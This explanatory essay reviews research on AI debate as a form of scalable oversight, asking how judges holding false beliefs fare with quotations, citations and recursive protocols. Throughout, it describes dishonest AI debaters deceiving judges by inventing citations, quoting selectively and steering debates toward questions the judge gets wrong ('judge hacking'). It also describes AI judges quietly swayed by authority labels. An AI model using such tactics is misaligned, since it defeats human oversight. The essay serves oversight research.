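The choice of judge can't explain the whole difference, because both studies used GPT-4o. Averaged over true and false beliefs, GPT-4o finished at 60.9% on the technology questions and at 77% to 79% with a persona on the COVID-19 claims. The studies differed in their debaters, their questions and the strength of the induced beliefs.

In the technology experiments, the large models' answers before the debate matched the belief in their instructions 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the beliefs of human judges. A sceptical persona probably gives much less direction on a particular claim about COVID-19. The human sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else before the debates, so a model that imitates them may have no false belief about the claim.

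Differences in knowledge don't explain the gap well. With no induced belief, GPT-4o was right on 86.4% of the technology questions before reading a debate, but on only 69.8% of the COVID-19 claims even after reading one. It apparently knew more about the technology, yet with an induced belief it did worse on the technology questions than on the COVID-19 claims.

The judges' instructions are a better explanation. Carro and colleagues told the judges to rely only on their assigned belief and the debate's arguments, not on their general knowledge, but also allowed them to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Models may well differ in how they weigh the instruction to judge from an assigned belief against the permission to revise it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mixed results may reflect this conflict more than any change of belief.

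### Is an instructed belief a fair stand-in?

An instructed belief is a seriously flawed substitute for a real misconception because the model usually knows the truth. When an honest debater brings up Concorde, a person who has never heard of it has to decide whether to trust the debater, while Claude has almost certainly read about Concorde and has to decide whether its instructions allow it to use that knowledge. In the odds model, the person needs strong evidence to overcome a strong prior belief. An instruction isn't a probability, so it isn't clear that any amount of evidence would overcome it.

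This could make instructed judges look harder to correct than mistaken ones. The difference between 13% and 37% suggests as much, but many of the wrong answers behind the 37% were probably guesses, which are easier to correct than misconceptions. Instructed judges might instead look easier to correct, because they have accurate knowledge to fall back on if the debate persuades them to drop the role, and a judge that learned the falsehood in training may not.

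Instructed beliefs resemble one realistic problem. A developer could write a judging prompt or marking guide that contains a factual error. The low correction rates suggest that debate often won't correct the judge's belief in that case.

To study real misconceptions, researchers could look for questions on which a model confidently and repeatedly gives the same wrong answer without being prompted to. They could also train a model on text that asserts a falsehood, then test whether debate corrects the model's belief. In both cases, the judge would not be instructed to stay in character.

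### When the critic knows more than the judge

Debate also gives mixed results when nobody has induced a belief in the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, an earlier paper from 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates had little benefit over having the judge answer directly, and they reduced accuracy somewhat when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The technology experiments loosely fit this pattern, since accuracy fell for both the small models and Claude Sonnet 4, which is fairly close in ability to the debating model.

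Elasky and colleagues looked for a more precise condition. In their debates, a proposer solves a problem and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. The critic is free to agree, so neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, they also had the proposer argue for its solution with no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

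They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions with a score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that approves every solution does badly even if most of them are correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
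| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims instead of testing them. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant.

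In the successful pairs, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts and didn't measurably improve the scores. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic beats the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Since the two conditions held or failed together in every pair, the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough.

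Both conditions are harder to meet when the judge has a misconception. A critic that learned from much the same text as the judge may share the false belief, and then it will not object to the false answer. If the critic does not share the belief, the judge still needs some way to check the critic's claims. When a critic claims that an input will break a program, the judge can run the program on that input, but it can check a claim about Concorde only against its own memory, which includes the misconception.

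## Answering a misconception with quoted and cited sources

When a debater quotes a source, the judge can check a claim against something besides memory. Either side can assert that Concorde did or didn't carry paying passengers. Because it did, the honest debater should easily find a newspaper report or encyclopaedia article confirming this, while the dishonest debater will struggle to find a reputable one that denies it.

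### What a quotation is worth

In the odds model, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 was enough to win over a judge who was 90% sure that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this evidence is a sentence from an encyclopaedia about Concorde's passenger service. The honest debater is certain to find such a sentence if the aircraft existed, but the judge thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that an encyclopaedia contains one by mistake if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.05 = 20.

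This calculation takes for granted that the quotation is real. Suppose the judge thinks that a debater who couldn't find a genuine quotation would make one up with probability f. Even if no such aircraft existed, the judge would then expect to see a quotation with probability 0.05 + 0.95f, so

ratio = 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95f).

If f is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.9. The judge's belief falls only from 0.90 to 0.83, and the judge's final probability for the false answer is 0.68, so the honest debater loses despite quoting accurately. One quotation can persuade this judge only if f is at most about 0.1.

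The program that runs the debate can remove the doubt by searching the source for the exact words and marking the quotation as verified if it finds them. A debater can then no longer pass off an invented quotation as genuine, so f drops to 0 and the ratio returns to 20. The table shows the probability that each judge gives to the false answer.

| Belief that no such aircraft existed | No quotation | One quotation, possibly invented | One verified quotation | Two verified quotations from independent sources |
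|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no opinion) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The most confident judge changes sides only after a second verified quotation, and only if the second source didn't copy from the first. Several unchecked quotations wouldn't be enough. If the judge thinks a liar has a 50% chance of inventing the whole set, the set's likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, however decisive the quotations would be if genuine.

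A verified quotation persuades a judge only as far as the judge trusts the source. The program confirms that the words appear in the encyclopaedia, but the judge estimated the 1 in 20 chance that the encyclopaedia is wrong. A judge who distrusts official accounts might put it at 1 in 5. The ratio would then be only 5, and the honest debater would lose even though the quotation was verified.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

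The main experiments with quotations use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Only the debaters know the story. Stories suit this purpose because the text determines what is true in the plot, whereas an encyclopaedia can be wrong about a real subject such as Concorde.

The first results were discouraging for debate but not for quotations. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Judges had 90 seconds per question and could skim the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts for each answer, and some saw the story,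 the excerpts and the arguments. Judges could click on an excerpt to find it in the story and confirm that it was genuine.

With the story alone, judges were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

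The writers in that experiment couldn't reply to each other, which might explain why their arguments didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. It also gave the judges more time, up to five minutes per judgment, and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

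Debate did better when the judges had no access to the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotes as verbatim. By the end of a debate, the two debaters together had revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

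Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. Their program labelled each quotation verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified if it didn't, and they told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Each debate had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and had another model pick the one most likely to convince the judge.

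| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

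These AI debaters are now several generations old, so we can't tell from the figures what current systems would achieve. The second row suggests that the quality of quoting matters. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate. The judges also rated its evidence worse.

Most of these comparisons test debate with quotations against consultancy with quotations, so they can't show what the quotations contribute. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, running debates with arguments only, quotations only, and both. The judge was least accurate with arguments only, because the dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. The judge was most accurate with quotations only, and adding arguments helped the dishonest debater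 more than the honest one. The three conditions ranked the same way in consultancy.

Together with the excerpts that helped human judges in 2022, this is fairly good evidence that much of the help judges get from a debate comes from the quotations. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read. The supersonic debate would also be hard to judge from quotations alone, because somebody has to explain how a flight ban bears on whether anyone was flying.

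Selecting for persuasiveness also improved judges' accuracy in debate and reduced it in consultancy. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. Rewarding debaters for winning can therefore lead them to quote accurately, provided the judge credits only accurate quotations.

### Judges with nothing to unlearn

The judges in these experiments lacked information but didn't hold a misconception. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers list this as a limitation, saying they didn't test debate against strong existing views. In the worked example, a judge like this leans slightly towards the truth before seeing any quotation, so good results with such judges are weak evidence about someone who starts at 0.9 or 0.99.

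The wrong verdicts in that study offer a little evidence about judges with false beliefs. The researchers tagged each wrong verdict with its causes, sometimes more than one. In 29% of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's. The published percentages fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so this was about seven debates out of 154. The judges hadn't read the story, so they probably formed these intuitions from the wording of the question or from general ideas about how people and plots behave. Verified quotations were available in all of these debates but didn't dispel the false intuition in time.

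A more common problem, seen in 46% of the wrong verdicts, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that when their human judges got a debate wrong, the usual cause was a weak case from the honest debater, mostly because it had picked poor quotations.

Picking the right quotation should be even harder when the judge has a misconception that the honest debater doesn't know about. The question in the supersonic debate is about American policy, so the obvious text to quote is the 1973 ban. A judge who thinks there were no supersonic airliners may read the ban as a precaution against something nobody had built. A sentence about Concorde's passengers would change this judge's mind, but an honest debater who takes Concorde for granted may not bother to quote it.

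Letting the judge say which step seems wrong could help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, though, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment between rounds. Those judges had no misconception to reveal, so the result is weak evidence about judges who do.

Carro and colleagues found that their AI judges mostly failed to benefit from debate, unlike the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study. They offer a plausible explanation, which is that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. They apply this explanation only to the AI judges. Their human judges became more accurate even though the debaters had no source text to quote, so an existing belief isn't always an obstacle, at least if people hold it loosely.

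The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues involved judges with existing beliefs, but both debaters could cite web sources, so we can't tell how much the sources contributed to the result. A more direct test would be to repeat the supersonic debates with verified quotations in half of them. Without quotations, debate corrected about a third of the people who started with the wrong answer, which gives a baseline. The researchers would need to look separately at judges with a false general belief, and ideally at the most confident of these, because the model predicts the largest difference between a checked and an unchecked quotation for them.

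### Accurate quotations that support a false answer

Checking quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence, but the debater can still misuse real text. Parrish and colleagues give an example from a story about people trapped on an alien ship. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with the bounty hunters who are pursuing the passengers.

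Both writers accurately quoted the same passage, so a program that checks quotations would have passed both. In the passage, the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The honest writer used it to show that the ship serves its masters. The dishonest writer pointed out that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and concluded that the masters were probably bounty hunters.

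The honest writer's best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that. Irving and colleagues' digit experiment had the same flaw with dark pixels. Quotations favour whichever side needs to show that something exists. In the supersonic debate, that is the honest side, because one good report of a passenger flight refutes the claim that there were none. If the misconception is that something exists when it doesn't, the honest debater needs to find a trusted source that explicitly denies it.

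The dishonest debater in the supersonic debate can also cite real sources. In 1971, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, before anyone had finished a prototype. A newspaper report from that year would sound like strong support for the false answer, which says that the United States funded research into supersonic flight and gave up. That answer contains some truth, but the cancellation has little bearing on whether the government later banned supersonic passenger flights, because a country can abandon its own airliner and then ban foreign ones. Still, the judge who believes there were no such aircraft has just read a verified report that fits this belief. The honest debater has to spend part of a short turn explaining that the report is accurate but doesn't settle the question.

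Having an opponent seems to help against selective quoting. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, consultants, like debaters, could quote only genuine text as evidence, and human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters. With no opponent, those arguing for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Dishonest debaters won only 16% of their debates, since the opponent could quote what they had left out.

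Quotations also work less well when a misconception is common, because some of the people who believe it will have published it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, ran into this problem with GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search, reads the pages that come back, and writes an answer followed by a supporting quotation from one of them. The software restricts the quotation to exact text from the page, so GopherCite can't make one up.

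Human raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of a selection of factual questions and 67% of a selection of questions that asked for an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. But when Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, they found that a source could support an answer that was false. The system relied on whatever pages the search returned, and it could find misleading evidence even in authoritative sources.

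For example, a debater who has to argue that sharks don't get cancer can quote a popular 1990s book that made the claim in its title. The honest debater can quote a biologist who has found tumours in sharks, but the judge then has two verified quotations that contradict each other. The judge needs some knowledge of which source is better to decide between them, and a judge who has always believed the popular claim may well pick the wrong source.

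Menick and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, regardless of the quotation. This safeguard catches misleading quotations when the rater is right. But a rater with a misconception would follow the same instruction by rejecting true answers along with the evidence for them, and a system trained on those ratings would learn to look for sources that match the rater's beliefs.

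Menick and colleagues thought debate might eventually provide the check that quotation lacks, since an opponent could point out that a quotation is misleading. Khan and colleagues see quotation as a remedy for the weaknesses of debate. The two may help each other, but a widespread misconception makes both less reliable, because the sources are divided and the judge already favours one side.

The number of quotations can also sway people. In the single-turn experiment, each extra excerpt made judges who also read the arguments about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it accompanied. This may be partly because stronger cases have more excerpts. But a dishonest debater defending a popular falsehood could probably find many excerpts too, so it makes sense to limit how much each side may quote, as the later experiments did.

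### References that impress AI judges

A debater can also cite a source without quoting it. "A 1974 government report found that supersonic flight was not viable" contains no quotation for a program to check against the source, and a judge with no access to the report can't tell whether it exists. A dishonest debater can make up such a citation as easily as a bare assertion, and it may still sway the judge.

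Recent studies suggest that AI models do respond to references in this way. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on more than 220,000 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and invented citations. Adding a citation, whether real or invented, made the models hallucinate more often. The effect was largest for true claims with invented citations, where the hallucination rate rose by 3 to 22 percentage points. The effect was fairly small for legal claims, and the journal's prestige made almost no difference.

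The last finding suggests that the models reacted more to the presence of a citation than to its apparent quality. Given the result for true claims, an honest debater who is right but garbles a reference might also somewhat weaken its own case. However, the models in this test weren't judging debates, and no opponent challenged the citations.

Labels have a similar effect on models that compare two answers. According to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges most preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, then an unspecified human, then a language model, then an unknown source. They also favoured answers with a recent date. The judges almost never mentioned the labels when they explained their choices, so a developer who looked for this bias in the explanations would miss most of it.

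Warning the judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier findings that appeals to authority raise the score an AI judge gives an answer, even when the prompt tells the judge to disregard them. Khan and colleagues' AI judges sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified despite instructions not to, so labelling alone won't bring f down to zero.

It would be safer for the program to delete unverified quotations before the judge sees them and to block references it can't trace to a real document. These checks wouldn't catch a debater who misrepresents a real document. To address that, the debater would have to quote the relevant sentence, and the opponent would need access to the same document to show the surrounding text.

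The effect of an invented reference should also depend on what the judge already believes. A judge who holds a misconception has little reason to question a reference that agrees with it, and is more likely to suspect one that contradicts it. If so, the judge could discount the honest debater's genuine reference as a likely invention and accept the dishonest debater's invented one. The studies of AI judges described here don't test this, because they vary the citation or the label without also varying the judge's prior belief about the claim.

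### When judges do their own research

A judge who doubts both debaters could look up the answer. This would avoid the debaters' invented references and selective quoting, since the judge would choose what to read. But the judge would also choose what to search for and when to stop, and a wish to defend an existing belief could bias those choices.

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people checked GPT-4's answers online, shows how this can go wrong. The participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They rated how likely each answer was to be correct before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

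After this research, the participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Even on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the research left them more confident in its answer.

Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so some of what they found in their research must have made them doubt the wrong answers, though not enough to move them away from those answers.

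The participants' explanations suggest a reason. Many searched, found nothing that contradicted GPT-4, and took this as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". How much this should count depends on how likely the search was to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a search finds nothing against a right answer 95% of the time, but also finds nothing against a wrong answer 80% of the time, because the subject is difficult and the searcher is a beginner. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2 in favour of the answer, which should barely change anyone's mind. The participants seem to have treated an unsuccessful search as much stronger evidence than that.

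For each of the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist in the subject reviewed the six things it had told participants to investigate. On average, only 39% of these seemed likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

In a debate, the honest debater could supply better suggestions, because it has the right answer and is trying to lead the judge to it. Recchia and colleagues say that the bias they observed may not carry over to stronger methods, such as a debate with several rounds, or to questions that are easier to check.

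The supersonic question is much easier to check than one about surgery or the law of evidence. Once the honest debater has mentioned Concorde, a judge could search for the name and within a minute find photographs of passengers boarding. Carro and colleagues asked their participants not to look anything up, so their results may understate how well debate can correct this sort of misconception. But a dishonest debater that could choose which falsehood to defend would have good reason to avoid one that the judge could disprove with a single search. It would do better with one that takes hours to check, or one that the first page of search results repeats.

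## False beliefs at the end of a recursive debate

A claim that would take a judge hours to check may break down into smaller claims that take a minute each. In each round of a recursive debate, like those Barnes and colleagues ran, one debater splits a claim into smaller ones and the opponent picks one to dispute, until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to assess unaided. The judge's answer, called the leaf judgment, decides the debate.

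Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from software. One AI system proposes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library (a package of existing code), and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use differs from the one in the documentation. The judge can look up the version number and settle the debate without understanding the program.

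A misconception can do little harm when the last question is about a number on a screen. Other questions demand more of the judge.

### The judge as an oracle

Theorists describe recursive debate with two objects. One is a procedure M, which breaks a question down and combines the answers, and which we can think of as a set of written instructions. The other is a human oracle H, which answers the questions at the bottom. "Oracle" is a computer science term for a source of answers that a procedure can consult but can't look inside. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes

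H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. If a judge would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, H gives "yes" a probability of 0.9.

If every claim splits into q smaller ones for d rounds, the tree has q^d leaves. Splitting six ways for three rounds gives 216. To run M in full, the judge would have to answer all 216 questions, and real tasks would need far more. Debate shortens this by having the debaters follow one path down the tree, so the judge answers only the question at the leaf they reach.

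The shortcut can't be safer than the full procedure, so M has to give a safe answer even though H makes mistakes. M can correct for random mistakes by asking H again. If H is right 90% of the time on a question, the majority of three separate answers is right 97% of the time. But repetition makes a systematic error worse. If H is right only 10% of the time, the majority is right 3% of the time. M then has to reach the answer through different questions, which Irving calls "a lot to ask of M".

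### What a small question takes for granted

In the supersonic debate, the honest debater must establish four facts, and the dishonest debater disputes that any supersonic aircraft carried paying passengers. If the honest debater produces a 1978 airline timetable that lists a Concorde service from London to New York, the remaining question is whether the entry is correct or a misprint.

The flight took about three and a half hours and New York is five hours behind London, so the timetable shows the aircraft landing an hour and a half before it takes off. To make sense of this, the judge has to know that airlines print local times and allow for the time difference. The judge also needs a rough idea of the distance and the speed of sound, and must assume that the airline ran the flights it advertised. A judge with no opinion about supersonic aircraft may well work this out, but one who thinks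 they never existed has an easier explanation for the strange arrival time, and the dishonest debater only has to mention it.

Splitting the question into smaller ones helps a judge who can't follow a long argument, but it doesn't remove the judge's misconception. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment and a lack of the expertise needed for verification. Smaller questions help more with the lack of expertise than with the bias.

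Ending the debate at a different leaf would avoid the problem. London is about 5,500 kilometres from New York, so a flight of three and a half hours averages almost 1,600 kilometres an hour. That is faster than sound, which travels at about 1,200 kilometres an hour at sea level and more slowly higher up. The judge can check this arithmetic whatever they believe about aviation. But the opponent chooses which claim to dispute, so a dishonest one would concede the arithmetic and dispute the timetable.

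Changing who chooses the next claim doesn't necessarily help. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent gives each smaller claim a probability, and the debater who made the argument picks a claim whose probability it disputes. A dishonest opponent could give the claim about the arithmetic the correct probability and the claim about the timetable a low one. The honest debater would then have to challenge the timetable's probability, and the debate would end at the same leaf.

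### How rare errors can decide debates

Suppose that a judge gets 99% of leaves right. If the debaters chose leaves at random, the judge would be wrong in 1% of debates. But a dishonest debater can look for a leaf that the judge gets wrong. If it can steer towards any of 200 leaves, and the judge's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

This falls to 5% only if the judge is wrong on about one leaf in 3,900. The debater would still need to find a leaf that the judge gets wrong, either by knowing the judge or through training, and that leaf would have to matter to the answer.

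A misconception also makes errors cluster. Suppose the 200 leaves fall into ten groups of twenty, each group depends on one background belief, and the judge has a 1% chance of being wrong about each belief. The chance that a dishonest debater can find any mistake to exploit falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. But a judge who is wrong about one of these beliefs is wrong on all twenty leaves in that group. This makes the debate harder for an honest debater to rescue, because another line of argument on the same subject would depend on the same false belief.

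According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, suggests that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and urgently calls for solutions. Carro and colleagues also report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to test debate against the worst claims a hostile debater could reach, instead of relying on its average performance. The judge in the calculation gets 99% of leaves right, but could still decide most debates wrongly if a dishonest debater finds the remaining 1%.

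### Familiar questions and the ones debaters bring about

An error rate depends on which questions we count. Irving's claim G, the assumption that a protocol would need, is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions x drawn from a distribution μ. There are at least two candidates for μ: the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that turn up at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well.

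The questions that end debates can be very different from the questions people naturally face. For example, a debate might end on whether an aircraft can land before it takes off, which people rarely have to decide. Suppose a judge is wrong on one natural question in a thousand, but trained debaters end half their debates on those questions. The judge satisfies claim G on the natural distribution with ε = 0.001 and still gives the wrong answer in half the debates.

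A developer can always measure the induced distribution by recording the questions trained debaters ask, whereas the natural distribution may be hard to establish. Irving points out that claim G remains an assumption in both cases, because a developer who knows which questions come up still doesn't know how many of them the judge gets wrong. Further training can also change which questions come up, so an accuracy check on the old leaves may no longer apply.

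### Arguments that depend on a single leaf

The harm from a wrong leaf judgment depends on how much of the argument rests on it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice, who defends the claim, says how many do. If she says 50 out of 99, a single wrong paper overturns her conclusion, and her opponent, Bob, would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If she says 66, at least 17 of those papers must be wrong for her conclusion to be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by checking one at random.

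Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Let B stand for any set of smaller claims whose reversal would change the overall answer, and give each such set a weight w_B of zero or more. The sensitivity is

max Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the sets containing any one claim.

| Argument | Wrong claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 claims must be true | 1 | 4 |
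| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 |

The protocol limits sensitivity to ρ, and Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument exceeds this limit. Otherwise, Bob draws one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the same optimisation problem, and the debate continues on that claim. After d rounds, the judge answers a leaf. If Alice's original claim is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, however she plays. Long, obscure arguments are less useful to a dishonest debater under this protocol because Bob doesn't need to know which of the smaller claims is false.

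The limit offers less protection against a misconception. The supersonic argument needs all four of its facts, so its sensitivity is 4, almost the same as that of the argument from 66 papers. Both pass a limit of 4, because sensitivity depends on the share of the affirmed claims that would have to be wrong to overturn the argument. But one false belief about passenger flights is enough to overturn the supersonic argument, while the argument from 66 papers still holds after sixteen mistakes.

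Li and colleagues also assume that the judge answers every leaf correctly. If the tree is deep, even a small error rate can make true and false claims hard to tell apart. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Alice might lose only one debate in 1,024 when defending a false claim. If the judge is wrong on 1% of leaves, she would lose about one in 100 when defending a true one. Li and colleagues propose repeating the debate until a false claim would almost certainly have failed at least once, but after a thousand repetitions a true claim would almost certainly have failed too. A developer could compare failure rates instead, but telling a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1% would take tens of thousands of debates. A better protocol can't avoid the repetition, because Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only question the judge needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d.

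Brown-Cohen and colleagues need a related condition, stability, under which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the main claim. Without it, their protocol can reject true arguments, but an honest opponent can still defeat false ones on average. One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. According to the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, this works only if the pieces are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that questions to the judge can't establish independence. The pieces often won't be independent if the judge has a misconception, because it can give the judge a reason to reject all of them.

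*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. It suggests making computations robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing should help if the wording caused the mistake, but a judge who has never heard of Concorde will probably reject the timetable however the debaters phrase the question. Asking other people helps if they don't share the false belief.

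### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving, who was then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed building the judge's possible errors into the rules. Alice again defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it, and either of them may be the honest debater. The protocol has three steps:

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions. R(x) = 1 means that he has marked question x, and R(x) = 0 means that he hasn't.
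2. Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, so Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x comes from μ.
3. The debate proceeds. If it reaches an unmarked question, the judge's answer stands. If it reaches a marked one, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose that Alice is dishonest and argues that the United States only researched supersonic flight and gave up. The debate reaches the timetable, and the judge agrees with her that it contains a misprint. If claim G is true, the judge answers at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly. Bob can then mark all the wrong answers in advance and substitute the right ones, so Alice can't win by relying on any of the judge's mistakes.

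If Bob is the dishonest debater, he can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever answers he changes. Irving concludes that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists. When she is honest, the judge's own mistakes also count against her, so her argument may have to survive wrong answers to up to a fraction 2ε of the questions.

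When a judge has a misconception, the protocol can therefore stop the false answer from winning without helping the true one. If the honest debater, as Alice, defends the ban, the judge dismisses the timetable and Bob doesn't have to change anything. Alice loses unless she can reach the conclusion without the timetable. If the debaters argue each answer in turn under these rules, both answers may fail, and the developer should treat the question as unsettled. That is better for training than rewarding the falsehood, but it requires a debate that can end with neither answer accepted, and the judges in the supersonic experiment had to pick one.

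### A copy of the debater as the rule

Bob can't write down R, because the rule needs a verdict on every question that anyone might ask. Irving avoids this problem by using a saved copy of a debater, as in cross-examination. The debate starts with the question, and the system running it then saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Anyone who wants to know whether Bob has marked a question asks Cliff.

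The system resets Cliff to the saved state after each question, so he can't adjust his answers to earlier ones or to how the debate is going. This commits Bob to a fixed set of exceptions before he has heard Alice's argument. Alice and Bob both continue after the copy is made, so they can take Cliff's likely answers into account.

Before the debate goes further, the system draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many. If he marks none of 300, for example, we can be about 95% confident that he marks fewer than 1% overall. Even a much smaller ε would be fairly easy to check, because the questions go to an AI system rather than to people. The debate then continues, and Bob can set the answer to any question Cliff marks.

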